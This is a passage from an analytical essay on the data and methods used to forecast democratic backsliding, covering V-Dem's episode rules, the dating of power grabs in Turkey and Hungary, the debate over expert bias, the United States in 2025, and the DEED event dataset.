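In 2025, 44 countries were autocratizing, down from a record 50 in 2021. Eleven of the previous year's episodes had ended and ten new ones had begun, including in the United States, the United Kingdom and Italy. The fall from 50 is weak evidence that the trend has turned. Russia and Turkey left the list because their leaders had completed the move to autocracy, and V-Dem may still add countries to the 2025 count once their democracy scores have fallen by more than 0.10.

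Of the 44 countries, 28 were democracies when their episodes began, and 15 of those have broken down, which Nord and colleagues report as a rate of 54 percent. The rate is lower than the 77 percent for 1900 to 2019 mainly because these episodes are unfinished. Eight of the 13 surviving democracies joined the list only in the last two editions, so they have had little time to fail or recover.

### Who caused the fall

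The ERT data don't record who brought a country's democracy score down, so forecasting the onset of episodes isn't enough to predict power grabs by sitting leaders. German troops occupied Belgium, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Norway in 1940, and all four appear as democratic breakdowns. So does Argentina in 1966, after a military coup. Suriname has an episode in 1975 that coincided with its independence.

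Present-day cases are just as mixed. Mexico, El Salvador and Hungary are on the 2026 list because of their governments' actions, whereas Burkina Faso and Niger had military coups. Nord and colleagues say executive aggrandizement did not cause Peru's decline, which began in 2021. The country has had seven presidents since then, and some political scientists blame Congress for the decline.

The speed of the fall doesn't identify the cause either. Since 2000 there have been six one-year drops in V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index larger than the one in the United States in 2025. Five followed military coups and the sixth was Tunisia's self-coup. (The Liberal Democracy Index adds checks on the executive and the rule of law to the EDI. V-Dem's annual report uses it to display the size of changes, but finds the episodes with the EDI.)

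Episodes can leave out leaders' failed attempts to seize power. V-Dem ends a South Korean episode in 2023, so that episode does not include President Yoon Suk Yeol's failed attempt to impose martial law in December 2024.

Maerz and colleagues compared the episodes since 1946 with two lists of coups. They found that declines in democracies do not usually begin with a coup, and that when soldiers intervene, they typically do so towards the end. More than a third of the episodes that ended in breakdown included at least one coup attempt, and no episode that avoided breakdown included a successful one.

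They conclude that military intervention almost never helps a failing democracy and may contribute to its collapse. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. A junta that cancels elections turns the country into a closed autocracy, which counts as a breakdown by definition, so a successful coup could hardly appear alongside a surviving democracy. Armies may also intervene mostly where democracy is already collapsing. Powell and Thyne's list, one of the two used, leaves out self-coups, so the pattern may not hold for those.

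The timing is still useful to a forecaster, because conditions that make a coup likely should help predict how an episode ends much more than whether one will start. The timing also means that other people may finish a decline that a leader started. In Bolivia the episode began in 2006, when Evo Morales took office, and he went on to force out judges and replace them with loyalists. Democracy broke down in 2019, the year he resigned after mass protests and on the army's advice. His interim successor then postponed elections. The data show all this as one episode with one outcome, although Morales was responsible for only part of it.

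### Isolating the episodes that leaders caused

Williamson and colleagues filtered the ERT data to keep only cases of executive aggrandizement. They kept episodes that took place in democracies, lasted at least three years and showed signs that the incumbent was behind the decline. They removed any that opened with an overt power grab, which they identified by a military coup, a breakdown in the legislature or an aborted national election.

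The filter removed 40 of the 75 finished episodes. Democracy survived in three of these and broke down in 37. Nine of the 37 began with a coup. Another eleven began with a breakdown in the legislature or in the schedule of elections for the executive, which the researchers treat as a sign of a self-coup or another open seizure of power.

The filter therefore removes many of the fastest seizures by incumbents. It drops Uruguay in 1933 and Latvia in 1934, where the sitting leader shut down parliament, and Niger's self-coup of 2009. This suited a study of gradual decline, but a forecaster who trained a model on the remaining cases would teach it that leaders move slowly.

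The filter does keep some self-coups. When Williamson and colleagues reran it with the lower threshold of 0.05, the cases it kept included Peru from 1990 to 1992, which ended with Fujimori closing Congress. Peru passed because its score had been falling in the two years before he did so. The filter is therefore most likely to leave out a leader who attacks a healthy democracy without warning.

The three-year rule also drops leaders who destroyed a democracy quickly without any single dramatic act, because the study ends each failed case in the year of breakdown. Nicaragua's case, for example, is dated 2006 to 2007, and Daniel Ortega returned to the presidency in 2007. The rule also cannot be used in a live forecast, because nobody knows when an episode starts whether it will last three years.

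Seven surviving democracies passed the filter, and the researchers then read the history of each and threw out two. In Moldova from 2013 to 2017, corrupt politicians and businessmen had captured the state, and more than a billion dollars was stolen from the banks, but no chief executive had set out to weaken institutions to gain power. In Lesotho, Prime Minister Thomas Thabane suspended parliament in June 2014 to escape a vote of no confidence. Two months later, the head of the army, whom he was trying to dismiss, sent soldiers to seize buildings in the capital. The filter should have caught this as an overt power grab, but missed it because Lesotho's score only began its long fall in 2015, after Thabane had lost an election.

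The filter also affects how dangerous aggrandizement appears. Before Moldova and Lesotho were removed, 28 of the 35 remaining episodes had ended in breakdown, or 80 percent. With the 0.05 threshold, 30 of 45 had, or 67 percent. The extra cases are mostly democracies whose scores fell slightly and then recovered, such as Argentina from 2003 to 2009, and a forecaster who starts from 80 percent leaves them out.

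Even a correctly chosen episode can start before the leader of interest takes office. Serbia's began in 2010 with a fall from 0.634 to 0.618, but the steep decline came after Aleksandar Vučić's party entered government in 2012. In the release that Williamson and colleagues used, Hungary's began in 2006, when Orbán was in opposition. Modellers usually measure their predictors in the year before onset, so in these two countries they would be measuring a different government.

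The other way to isolate incumbents is to merge ERT with a list of takeovers such as Baturo and Tolstrup's. A modeller would keep only the episodes that have a takeover in the same country between the year before the episode began and the year it ended. This would recover cases like Niger, since the merger doesn't require a minimum episode length. But Baturo and Tolstrup's data stop in 2019, so the recent declines in Argentina, Slovakia and the United States would have no match. The merger would also leave out any takeover that did not lower the country's EDI score by at least 0.10, including most failed attempts and Xi Jinping's takeover in China.

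Adding a list of self-coups that runs to 2022 or later would fill some of the gap, but a self-coup that coincides with an episode did not necessarily cause it. Peru's president, Pedro Castillo, tried and failed to dissolve Congress in December 2022, so a merged dataset would mark Peru's current episode as led by the incumbent, against the judgement of V-Dem's own researchers. In Lesotho, using a time window wide enough to include Thabane's suspension of parliament would mean attributing to him a decline that took place largely under his rival, while soldiers repressed the opposition and the press.

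With only 92 episodes in democracies since 1900, a small team could apply both methods and read the history of every case where the results differ. Hindsight could bias their judgments, though, because people who already know that a democracy collapsed may be quicker to blame its leader. That would make leaders who undermine democracy look more dangerous than they are.

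## Dating the start of a gradual power grab

Even when researchers agree that a leader caused a decline, they may disagree about when it began. *Multiple Measurements, Elusive Agreement, and Unstable Outcomes* (Lueders and Lust, 2017) contrasts Peru, where Fujimori's self-coup has an exact date, with Russia under Vladimir Putin. Putin tightened the media laws in 2005, cracked down on opponents with an anti-terrorism law in 2006, made Dmitry Medvedev president in 2008 and put new limits on public assemblies, NGOs and the internet in 2011. None of these is clearly the moment Russia stopped being a democracy. The start of a takeover is just as hard to date. Prosecuting a few journalists may be the first step, but Lueders and Lust point out that this also happens in stable democracies.

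A forecaster needs a start date for the power grab, both to choose the years a model should learn from and to mark its forecasts right or wrong.

### Turkey's six possible start dates

Erdoğan's party, the AKP, won a majority in Turkey's parliament in 2002 and promised democratic reforms until about 2005. Maerz and colleagues cite evidence that the party intimidated journalists from the moment it took power, which would put the start at 2002. They also cite scholars who see the crackdown on the Gezi Park protests of 2013 as a clear sign that Turkey was autocratizing. The ERT rules put the start at 2007 in the release that Maerz and colleagues used, and at 2005 in the later release that Williamson and colleagues used.

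| Start | Reason for choosing it | Year before the start | AKP's time in power by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | Intimidation of journalists | 2001 | None |
| 2005 | ERT rules, data to 2022 | 2004 | 2 years |
| 2007 | ERT rules, data to 2019 | 2006 | 4 years |
| 2008 | ERT rules with the opening fall raised from 0.01 to 0.05 | 2007 | 5 years |
| 2013 | Gezi Park crackdown | 2012 | 10 years |
| 2014 | Turkey drops below the line between democracy and autocracy | 2013 | 11 years |

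The choice of start date affects what a model learns from the year before. If Turkey's power grab is dated to 2002, the model would use data from 2001, when the AKP did not yet govern. If it is dated to 2014, the only start date that a yes-or-no measure of democracy gives, the model would use data from 2013, by which time the party had ruled for eleven years, reshaped the Constitutional Court and put down the Gezi protests. The model would then link long rule, captured courts and repression to the end of democracy. That link is real, but it is little use as a warning because most of the decline has already happened by then.

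Even a two-year difference in onset dates between ERT releases can affect a comparison. Williamson and colleagues paired democracies that survived with similar ones that broke down, and compared them using the year before each country's episode began. They compared Ecuador in 2006 with Turkey in 2004, and found clear differences on eight of 23 indicators, seven of them in Ecuador's favour. With the older release's onset date, they would have used Turkey in 2006 and might have found a different gap.

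### The confirmation delay

The invented country from the previous section, with scores of 0.80, 0.78, 0.75, 0.73 and 0.69, has its onset in year 2, but the ERT rules confirm it only in year 5. The scores are also published with a delay. Our World in Data's *Democratic change* (2026), which republishes the ERT data, added the figures for 2025 in March 2026 and expects the next update in March 2027. On that schedule, a decline that began in January of year 2 would enter the dataset more than four years later.

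The code in the V-Dem Institute's *Get episodes of regime transformation (ERT)* assigns start years retrospectively. For long rises, it finds every run of years that might be an episode, discards those whose highest and lowest scores differ by less than 0.10, and then gives the remaining runs a start year. The rules for long falls mirror these.

The 2020 codebook by Edgell and colleagues shows this effect. Its data run to 2019, but the latest autocratization episode starts in 2017, so a modeller who relied on this edition would have concluded that no country began to autocratize in 2018 or 2019. A later release, used by Williamson and colleagues, has three more years of scores and dates the start of the declines in El Salvador and Benin to 2018.

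### How the delay inflates test scores

Researchers can use later data to define an event, since every forecast is about the future. But letting a model learn from information that did not exist at the date of its forecast is a mistake, which statisticians call leakage.

Suppose a researcher trains a model on the years up to 2005 and tests it on the years from 2006 onwards. Some of the onsets dated to 2003–2005 are in the data only because the scores kept falling in 2006–2008. The training data therefore contain information about which countries were in decline during the test period, and the test will overstate the model's accuracy.

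The layout of the ERT file makes a cruder error possible, which is to include information about the future among the predictors. Edgell and colleagues fill in each episode's start and end years for the year before it begins, so the row for the year before a decline can contain the date when the decline ends. Another column records whether an episode will begin the following year. That column is a sensible outcome to predict, but a modeller who left it among the predictors would get almost perfect scores.

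Dropping the years inside an episode causes a problem that is harder to spot. Modellers drop them because a decline can't begin when it is already under way. But a live forecaster can't drop them, because nobody knows yet that the decline is real. Suppose ten countries start to decline during a test, and each decline takes three more years to confirm. In the rows the modeller kept, the model issues 60 warnings and 6 come true, a precision of 10 percent. In live use it would also have made 30 forecasts for the ten countries during the unconfirmed years. If it warned in 24 of those, none would count as correct, because the onset had already passed, and its precision would fall to 6 out of 84, or about 7 percent.

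Dropping the years inside episodes can also make a falling score look like a sign of safety. The year before an onset can't be one in which the score fell by 0.01 or more, because the rules would then have dated the onset a year earlier. The remaining years with a fall are therefore mostly ones in which the decline never became an episode. A model that uses last year's change in the score as a predictor will associate a recent fall with low risk. It would give the invented country a low risk at the end of year 2.

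The most thorough solution is to use the data as V-Dem published them each year. To test a forecast for 2020, the modeller takes the release available at the start of 2020, runs the ERT rules on it and trains only on the onsets that its scores confirm. However, according to Lueders and Lust, V-Dem released its dataset in January 2016, so such a test can cover only about ten years, which contain few onsets.

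For earlier years, a modeller can cut today's series short at each date and apply the rules to the remaining data. This removes the delay but not the hindsight in the scores. Experts who scored Turkey for 2005 a decade later knew what Erdoğan had done since, and may therefore have scored the early years more harshly.

Leaving out the last few years before each test takes less work. V-Dem's code marks an episode as uncertain if it ends less than five years before the data do, so five years is a reasonable gap. For a test starting in 2006, the training data would end in 2000. Five years might still be too short for declines as slow as Hungary's. The gap also removes the most recent cases from training, and these are probably the most relevant to the present.

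The simplest option is to predict something other than the start, such as whether a country's score will fall by at least 0.05 over the next two years. For the invented country, the answer is yes in year 1 (0.80 to 0.75), year 2 (0.78 to 0.73) and year 3 (0.75 to 0.69). This target requires no starting year, a warning in year 3 counts as correct, and a gap of two years between training and testing is enough. V-Dem's own target, a drop in regime category, also needs no later data, but it would have recorded Turkey's loss of democracy only in 2014. It also depends on the cut-offs between categories, and *Re-examining thresholds of continuous democracy measures* (Kasuya and Mori, 2021) points out that such cut-offs often have no theoretical or empirical justification.

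### Thresholds, revisions and noise

The largest test of the ERT thresholds covers long rises in autocracies' democracy scores rather than long falls. The appendix to *A New Approach to the Quantitative Study of Democratization* varies all five thresholds at once. The opening rise ranges from 0.005 to 0.015, the total rise from 0.05 to 0.15, and the number of quiet years allowed from three to seven. The two reversals that end an episode have similar ranges. For each of the 59,895 combinations, the researchers checked which country-years fell inside an episode. The classifications hardly changed, except that a large minority of the 105 country-years in still-open episodes usually fell outside any episode when the thresholds changed.

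The test is reassuring about the middle years of episodes but much less informative about when they start and end. If the start of a five-year episode moves by one year, four of its five years are unchanged, so it would still look stable by this measure, but a forecaster predicting onsets would have the wrong year. Open episodes, the ones forecasters have to deal with in real time, are the least stable.

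For declines in democracies, the number of episodes changed considerably when Williamson and colleagues tested different thresholds. Amanda Edgell, who helped to build ERT, co-authored both studies, so the two tests are not fully independent of the dataset's makers. The number of quiet years needs particular care because, as Edgell and colleagues warn, it also sets how long a country must remain an electoral autocracy before the rules count a breakdown. Changing it therefore alters the outcomes as well as the dates.

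V-Dem recalculates its scores every year, which can also move onsets. Finland's episode before the Second World War starts in 1937 in the release used by Maerz and colleagues, and in 1939 in the one used by Williamson and colleagues. Mali, Georgia and North Macedonia, three of the five democracies that Maerz and colleagues list as having narrowly avoided breakdown, are missing from the later list of survivors. The earlier release has the United States in an ongoing episode that began in 2015, but V-Dem's 2026 report counts it as a new case. A model that warned about the United States in 2014 would therefore be right or wrong depending on the release used to score it.

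A fall of 0.01 is also small enough to happen by chance. Suppose a stable democracy's score changes at random each year, with a standard deviation of 0.01. It would then fall by 0.01 or more in about 16 percent of years. The ERT rules allow four quiet years between falls, so they would count a chance dip in any of the five years before a real decline as part of that decline. The probability of at least one such dip is about 58 percent. In this example, more than half of the onsets would be dated too early, and the predictors would come from the wrong year and perhaps the wrong government.

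V-Dem's published ranges can't settle whether a particular dip is real, because the ranges for two years can overlap heavily even when the score truly fell. Each range describes the uncertainty in a country's level, and some of the error, such as an expert's habitual harshness, is the same in both years and cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other. A better check would be to run the ERT rules on many plausible versions of a country's whole history, keeping the correlation between years, and count how often each year comes out as the onset. This might give a 40 percent chance of 2005 and a 35 percent chance of 2007. A modeller could then weight the two years by those probabilities instead of choosing one.

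### Other ways to choose a start

Change-point detection is a family of statistical methods for finding when a series starts to behave differently. Some use the whole series to choose the break that best separates, for example, a flat stretch from a sloping one. These could date the start of a power grab better than a fixed trigger does. In Serbia, a method that selected the sharpest bend would probably pass over the small fall of 2010 and choose a year closer to when Vučić's party entered government. Maerz and colleagues suggest a related idea, using machine learning to find common patterns in the scores, but leave it to future research.

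A change-point method that looks back over the whole series has the same leakage problem as ERT, but other change-point methods use only the data available so far. One of them adds up each year's fall beyond a small allowance and raises an alarm when the total reaches a set threshold. With an allowance of 0.01 a year, the invented country's running total is 0.01 in year 2, 0.03 in year 3, 0.04 in year 4 and 0.07 in year 5. A threshold of 0.05 would raise the alarm in year 5, no sooner than ERT confirms the episode. A threshold of 0.03 would raise it in year 3, but would also produce more false alarms in countries whose scores dip and recover. Better statistics can make this trade-off between speed and false alarms more explicit, but they can't remove it with only one score a year.

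Borrowing a date from another dataset works best for visible events such as coups, which are already easy to date. Lueders and Lust compared measures of regime change from 13 datasets and found extremely low agreement on when regimes changed. Agreement was higher around elections and coups, which suggests that researchers are often dating a visible event rather than the change itself. For example, all four datasets that Maerz and colleagues compare record Turkey's 1980 coup as a breakdown. Lueders and Lust also repeated the analyses from nine articles in leading journals using different measures of regime change, and the findings often did not hold up.

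The last option is to date the start from the leader's first hostile act, such as a law that removes judges. The Democratic Erosion Consortium's *DEED ACE Codebook* (2025) describes event data that could support this, with the month, actor and target of each event. Monthly dates are more precise than yearly ones, and naming the actor helps separate the leader's acts from those of generals or rival parties.

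A modeller who dates the start of a power grab from a leader's first hostile act must decide which acts are hostile enough to count. If only acts followed by a long decline count, the date still depends on later information. The modeller could avoid this by fixing a list of acts in advance and counting the first one under every leader, whatever happened next. Many of these acts would not lead to a takeover. Some prosecutions of journalists, for example, do not. The modeller could then estimate how often a first hostile act leads to a takeover, which is not possible with the ERT data.

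## Legal power grabs and the dispute over how to measure them

A list of hostile acts is useful only if researchers can tell which acts are hostile, and a careful leader can make each one look ordinary. In *Stealth Authoritarianism* (2015), the legal scholar Ozan Varol argued that open repression became riskier after the Cold War, so leaders who wanted to keep power turned to tools that democracies also use, such as libel suits, election rules and surveillance laws. According to de Sa e Silva, the political scientist Javier Corrales called the practice "autocratic legalism", and the legal scholar Kim Lane Scheppele developed and popularized the idea.

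In *Autocratic Legalism* (2018), Scheppele argues that observers can learn to spot these leaders early because the leaders borrow tactics from one another and often follow a script. Her first warning sign is an elected leader's concerted and sustained attack on the institutions meant to check him. Because this is a pattern of conduct, a single law will rarely reveal it.

### Hungary's borrowed parts

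Fidesz used its two-thirds majority to change four parts of the Hungarian state within two years of taking office in 2010. Each change resembled something in an established democracy.

| Change | Familiar counterpart | What it did in Hungary |
|---|---|---|
| Constitutional Court, 2010–11 | Germany's parliament also elects constitutional judges by two-thirds majorities | No German party holds two thirds alone, so rivals must agree. Fidesz did, and it changed the nomination rules and enlarged the court from 11 judges to 15 |
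| Media Council, 2010 | Many democracies give regulators long terms to protect them from politicians | Parliament filled all five seats with Fidesz's nominees for nine years, which protected them from the next government |
| Constitution, 2011 | Many democracies require a special majority to change basic laws | Later governments needed two thirds to change the laws on courts, elections and the media |
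| Election law, 2011 | Britain elects its members of parliament in single-seat districts, in one round | Fidesz redrew the districts. In 2014, about 45 percent of the party-list vote gave it two thirds of the seats |

These changes were dangerous in combination. The election law helped Fidesz keep its two-thirds majority, that majority let it choose the judges who would review the election law, and the constitution made the changes hard for an ordinary majority to undo. Scheppele had earlier called such a country a "Frankenstate", because its leaders assemble it from parts that work well elsewhere.

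Hungary's score on V-Dem's Electoral Democracy Index (EDI) fell by an average of only 0.01 a year from 2006 to 2017. V-Dem dates the breakdown of democracy there to 2018, seven years after the new constitution.

Some of this delay comes from how V-Dem builds the index. The EDI, which the episode rules use, leaves out the courts' limits on the executive, which belong to the Liberal Democracy Index (LDI). Capturing a constitutional court therefore has little direct effect on the EDI. V-Dem's experts also rate elections only in years when a country holds one, as V-Dem explained when it released its 2026 dataset. Hungary's election law of December 2011 therefore could not affect those ratings until the April 2014 election.

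### The case that experts record too much decline

*Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (Little and Meng, 2024) makes the opposite complaint about expert scores, suggesting that the worldwide decline they show may be partly an illusion. Experts deciding whether an election was "free and fair" may judge more harshly after years of news about failing democracies. It is much easier to agree on whether the ruling party lost.

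They therefore collected facts of the second kind from several existing datasets, most of them for the years from 1980 to 2020 or 2021.

| Observable indicator | Trend |
|---|---|
| Ruling party loses the election | More common from 1980 to 2000, with no clear trend afterwards |
| Winner's share of votes or seats | Generally falling |
| Multiparty competition, scored 0 to 1 | Rose from about 0.7 to 0.95 in the 1990s, then stable |
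| Executive controls every law-making chamber | Over 70 percent of countries before the 1990s, about 55 percent around 2010 |
| Attempts to evade term limits | No clear trend from 2000 to 2018 |
| Journalists in jail for their work | Rising since about 2000 |
| Journalists murdered | Falling since about 2008 |

Little and Meng averaged twelve indicators into an index, leaving out the figures on journalists. The index kept rising slowly after 2000, while the V-Dem and Freedom House averages declined modestly. When they weighted countries by population, their index also fell from about 2018, but the fall depended heavily on India and China.

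They accept that leaders might have switched to subtler methods that such facts don't capture. But they argue that leaders take control of the media and the election commission to stay in office, so if many more were succeeding, ruling parties should be losing less often than before, and ruling parties still lose about as often as they did.

This is a strong argument against claims of a worldwide collapse, but Little and Meng acknowledge a gap in it. Ruling parties might have become less popular and cheated more to make up for it, which would keep the rate of defeats flat while elections became less fair. Little and Meng know of no evidence that this happened, but their evidence doesn't rule it out.

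Little and Meng's indicators would also have been a poor guide to Hungary between 2010 and 2014, when Fidesz passed all four changes in the table above. Voters threw out the Socialists in 2010, and Little and Meng carry each election result forward until the next one, so their data would show a defeated ruling party for that whole period. Fidesz's two thirds of the seats also fell short of the 75 percent above which one of their sources marks a legislature as less competitive. Little and Meng do believe that Hungary's democracy declined, and they warn against using their index to score single countries, but forecasters need such scores.

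### V-Dem's defence

Knutsen, Marquardt and colleagues (2024) replied for V-Dem in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding*, criticising Little and Meng's index. The index gives China a perfect score from 1982 to 2017, including the year of the Tiananmen Square massacre, largely because China's constitution had term limits and many of the other indicators are missing for China. Turkey gets its highest score, 0.95, in 1980, the year of a military coup.

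Missing data is a bigger problem than these oddities. In 43 percent of the country-years, at least a quarter of the indicators are missing. Knutsen and colleagues found that countries with missing indicators were more likely to be declining on the EDI, so an average of the available indicators is biased towards finding no decline.

They also looked for signs that V-Dem's experts had grown more pessimistic. V-Dem lets experts revise their old scores, and an expert who had become gloomier might lower them. Between the 2019 and 2023 releases, fewer than 1.4 percent of experts changed their scores on any of the 23 expert-rated indicators in the EDI, and the changes did not lean towards pessimism. The decline was also uneven. From 2012 to 2022, the EDI clearly fell in 32 countries, clearly rose in 11, and showed no significant change in more than 100. Ratings of censorship and of pressure on civil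 society fell much more often than ratings of vote buying, as one would expect if leaders had switched methods.

Neither test settles the question. Experts could rate each new year more harshly without revising their earlier ratings, which would produce a false decline. An uneven decline rules out only a bias that affects every country equally. News coverage of failing democracies concentrates on a few countries, such as Hungary, and might bias experts' ratings of those countries more than others. Knutsen and colleagues concede that V-Dem's statistical model, which corrects for habitually strict or lenient experts, probably could not correct for all of a country's experts becoming stricter together.

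Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues (2025) tested Little and Meng's suspicion more directly with an experiment in *Global Trends and Expert Perceptions*. They surveyed 334 V-Dem experts, about a fifth of those who rated countries in 2024, of whom 88 percent thought that democracy had declined worldwide over the past decade. They asked a randomly chosen half about the world first and then about their own country, and asked the other half in the reverse order. If pessimism about the world lowers experts' ratings of their own countries, the first group should have given lower ratings.

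Experts who thought about global democracy first rated their own country lower, but the difference was too small to rule out chance. On a scale from 0 (substantial decline) to 1 (substantial increase), their average rating was 0.31, compared with 0.35 for the other group. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from a drop of 0.11 to a rise of 0.02. As a comparison, Marquardt and colleagues also asked about the quality of local restaurants. Experts who had just thought about global democracy rated the restaurants lower too, and this effect was larger and statistically significant. Marquardt and colleagues interpret this as a sign that experts keep their mood out of judgments in their field. But a question can't do much to remind experts of something that 88 percent of them already believed, so the experiment was a weak test of whether years of bad news affect their ratings.

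Their other analysis compared each expert's outlook with the ratings that person had given V-Dem. Experts who were pessimistic about the world recorded slightly worse trends. In a simulation, replacing the actual mix of experts with an equally optimistic one moved the typical change in a rating from −0.03 to +0.04. The researchers call this shift small, which it is on a scale from −1 to 1. But the average change these experts recorded in the indicators of liberal democracy between 2012 and 2023 was only −0.03. If the whole relationship came from bias, it would be large enough to produce that average decline. The researchers doubt that it did, because watching their own country decline may well make experts pessimistic about the world.

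The two sides agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. Little and Meng (2024), in *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding*, note that everyone in the exchange agrees that some democracies are declining or breaking down. V-Dem reports that most countries were about as democratic in 2025 as in 2015. The two sides disagree mainly about a small change in a world average. A forecaster cares more about whether experts are wrong about particular countries, and neither side has much evidence on that.

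### Predicting the experts' scores from facts

Weitzel, Gerring and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Backsliding with Observables*, tried to combine the two approaches. They trained a random forest, a method that averages the predictions of many decision trees, to reproduce expert scores from facts such as parties' vote shares, the right to vote and changes of government. They used only data from before 2000, assuming that worry about backsliding had not yet influenced how experts rated those years, and then predicted the scores for later years. Actual scores below the predictions would mean that the relation between the facts and the ratings had changed.

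The predicted scores declined, but later and less than some of the original scores. Weitzel and colleagues conclude that the average level of democracy has stagnated or, at most, fallen modestly, and that Freedom House's scores fit the recent facts particularly badly. This partly supports Little and Meng, and it is harder to dismiss because two of Weitzel's colleagues, John Gerring and Daniel Pemstein, also signed V-Dem's reply.

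The method can't show which of two changes caused a gap between the predicted and actual scores. Experts may have become harsher since 2000, or leaders may have learned to hold competitive-looking elections while removing other checks, so that the same facts about elections now go with less democracy. Hungary in 2013 would produce a gap for the second reason.

### The United States since 2025

Huq and Ginsburg (2018) warned that US constitutional safeguards were weak against gradual decline, which they thought much more likely than sudden collapse. In V-Dem's data for 2025, the US EDI fell from 0.84 to 0.74, the largest drop of any country that year, and its LDI fell from 0.75 to 0.57. Of the 25,464 country-years since 1789 with an LDI score, only 36 had a bigger one-year drop. Nord and colleagues report that the United States lost its status as a liberal democracy for the first time in more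 than fifty years. Verfassungsblog's *Losing Liberal Democracy* notes that V-Dem still classes it as an electoral democracy with free and fair elections.

Most of the fall came from indicators that Little and Meng would distrust, such as oversight of the executive, censorship, and academic freedom. Ratings of elections, voting rights, and freedom of association changed much less or not at all. The election ratings could hardly have changed, because they were still based on the 2024 election.

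On Little and Meng's indicators, the United States in 2025 would look healthy. The ruling party had lost the last two presidential elections, several parties competed, and the constitution still limited presidents to two terms. The only change for the worse would be the president's party controlling both chambers of Congress, which Little and Meng regard as possibly routine. Agreement between V-Dem and other well-known ratings would add less evidence than it seems to. Pew Research Center presents V-Dem's rating alongside those of Freedom House and the Economist Intelligence Unit, but Freedom House also relies on experts, who read much of the same news as V-Dem's.

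V-Dem's plausible range for the 2025 EDI is 0.69 to 0.79, and even the upper end is below the best estimate for 2024, which gives some reassurance that the score fell. But the range would not widen if all the experts made the same mistake. Many of them are academics, and academic freedom is among the indicators that fell most. They may be the people best informed about what happened in universities, or the least able to judge it calmly. The total fall of 0.10 only just meets the threshold for an autocratization episode, so slightly milder ratings could have kept the United States off the 2026 list.

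Experts have overreacted to events in the United States before. Polity's compilers lowered the country's score from 10 to 8 after Donald Trump's election in 2016, to 7 in 2019 and to 5 in 2020, which is below the usual cut-off for a democracy. Little and Meng point out that the 2020 score put the country level with Somalia and Haiti and below its own score in the era of racial segregation. A modeller who relied on Polity would have recorded the end of American democracy in a year when voters removed the president in an election. There was a real threat, since Trump tried to overturn the result.

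Hungary's 2026 election raises a similar doubt about V-Dem, which had classed the country as an electoral autocracy since 2018. Orbán lost power in that election, so the label should not be read as a forecast that the ruling party can't lose. His defeat does not show that the earlier elections were fair, since a strong enough opposition can win an unfair election.

### What each error does to a forecast

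Suppose a dataset covers 1,000 country-years in which 20 power grabs occurred. The coders record 15 of them, miss 5 that leaders carried out lawfully, and add 10 that did not happen. A perfect model would warn of exactly the 20 real cases, but only 15 of its warnings would match the 25 recorded events. Its measured precision would be 75 percent and its measured recall 60 percent, both lower than the scores of a model that reproduced the coders' mistakes.

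When training data miss a power grab, a model learns to treat the conditions behind it as safe. If Hungary's years from 2010 to 2013 are coded as uneventful, the model will treat a two-thirds majority and a redesigned court as harmless and give a low risk to the next leader who uses the same methods. Switching to measures based on observable facts makes this worse, because many of those facts change only once a leader can no longer lose. The model would then learn to recognise takeovers that are already complete.

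False cases distort forecasts most if they have become more common over time. If experts have grown harsher since 2010, the data contain too many recent events, and a model will link these to anything else that has spread in the same period, such as social media. Its forecasts will be too high once the experts' standards stop rising. The same bias can also make the model look more accurate in tests than it is. A modeller who predicts the EDI from V-Dem's ratings of press freedom is partly using one set of expert opinions to predict another, and a pessimistic expert may lower both. Holding out later years for testing doesn't remove this problem, because the same people may have rated those years too.

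A modeller can limit the harm by training one model on the EDI or LDI and another on observable outcomes, and treating a country as uncertain when the two forecasts differ. The experts who rate the predictors should not be the ones who rate the outcome, and V-Dem publishes expert-level data that can be used to check this. For the United States, the modeller should report results once with 2025 coded as the start of a decline and once with it coded as an ordinary year. The November 2026 congressional elections will be the first national vote since the scores fell, and V-Dem's experts will rate them for the data release due in March 2027.

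## Event records of court-packing, media capture and electoral manipulation

A yearly score can show that a country's courts became weaker in 2015, but not who weakened them or in which month. An event dataset has a row for each law, arrest or cancelled election, with its date, the actor responsible and the target.

Events can also reveal changes that simple facts about elections do not show. Charts published with *An Events-Based Approach to Understanding Democratic Erosion* track the twelve components of Little and Meng's index in Turkey from 2000 to 2020. Seven components never changed, even though the period included the 2010 referendum on the Constitutional Court and Erdoğan's purge of judges, police and civil servants after the failed coup of 2016.

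### The Democratic Erosion Event Dataset

The Democratic Erosion Consortium, a network of more than 70 universities, started the Democratic Erosion Event Dataset (DEED) in 2018. Students on a shared course write case studies of countries where democracy may be eroding, and coders turn the case studies into rows of data. For version 7, coders also used the annual country reports of Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political rights and civil liberties. According to the consortium's *DEED v7 Dataset Release* (2025), this increased the dataset from 5,985 events to 23,421, in 156 countries between 2000 and 2023, though the codebook gives slightly lower totals. DEED has about six events per country per year, whereas Goldsmith's list has about one self-coup per 77 country-years.

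Coders first pick out the events related to erosion from the case studies and Freedom House reports, then use the codebook to give each one a category, an actor, a target and dates. In the summer of 2025 they rechecked every row and merged duplicates, which arose when a student and Freedom House had described the same event.

DEED sorts its 76 categories into four types. Precursors often come before democratic erosion, symptoms are the erosion itself, resistance is any pushback against it, and destabilizing events weaken an autocracy. The main categories for courts, media and elections are as follows.

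| Area | Precursors | Symptoms | An example of a symptom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courts | Delegitimizing or weakening the judiciary | Reduction in judicial independence | Poland's ruling party lowers the retirement age of Supreme Court judges |
| Media | Media bias | Media repression; state-controlled media | Ethiopia's authorities shut down the newspaper *Addis Standard* in 2020 |
| Elections | Malapportionment; fraud and voter suppression; electoral violence | Systemic reduction in election freedom and fairness; systemic electoral violence | Venezuela's electoral council bars 16 opposition parties from nominating candidates in 2024 |

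For courts, the Democratic Erosion Consortium's codebook classes talk as a precursor and formal change as a symptom. President Jair Bolsonaro's 2021 request that Brazil's Senate impeach a Supreme Court judge is a precursor because it left the court as it was. The line is less consistent for elections, where malapportionment counts as a precursor even though it changes the rules. A modeller therefore can't assume that precursors come early. A symptom also doesn't prove that a democracy is collapsing. The codebook's examples of symptoms include a Spanish public-safety law that led to fines for disrespecting the police.

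Media repression is the most common symptom in the data, but the category includes attacks on journalists by criminals as well as by governments, such as the 2006 murder of a Mexican crime reporter who had written about the drug trade. Version 7 added columns for the actor and target, so modellers can now exclude these cases.

### One law, from report to row

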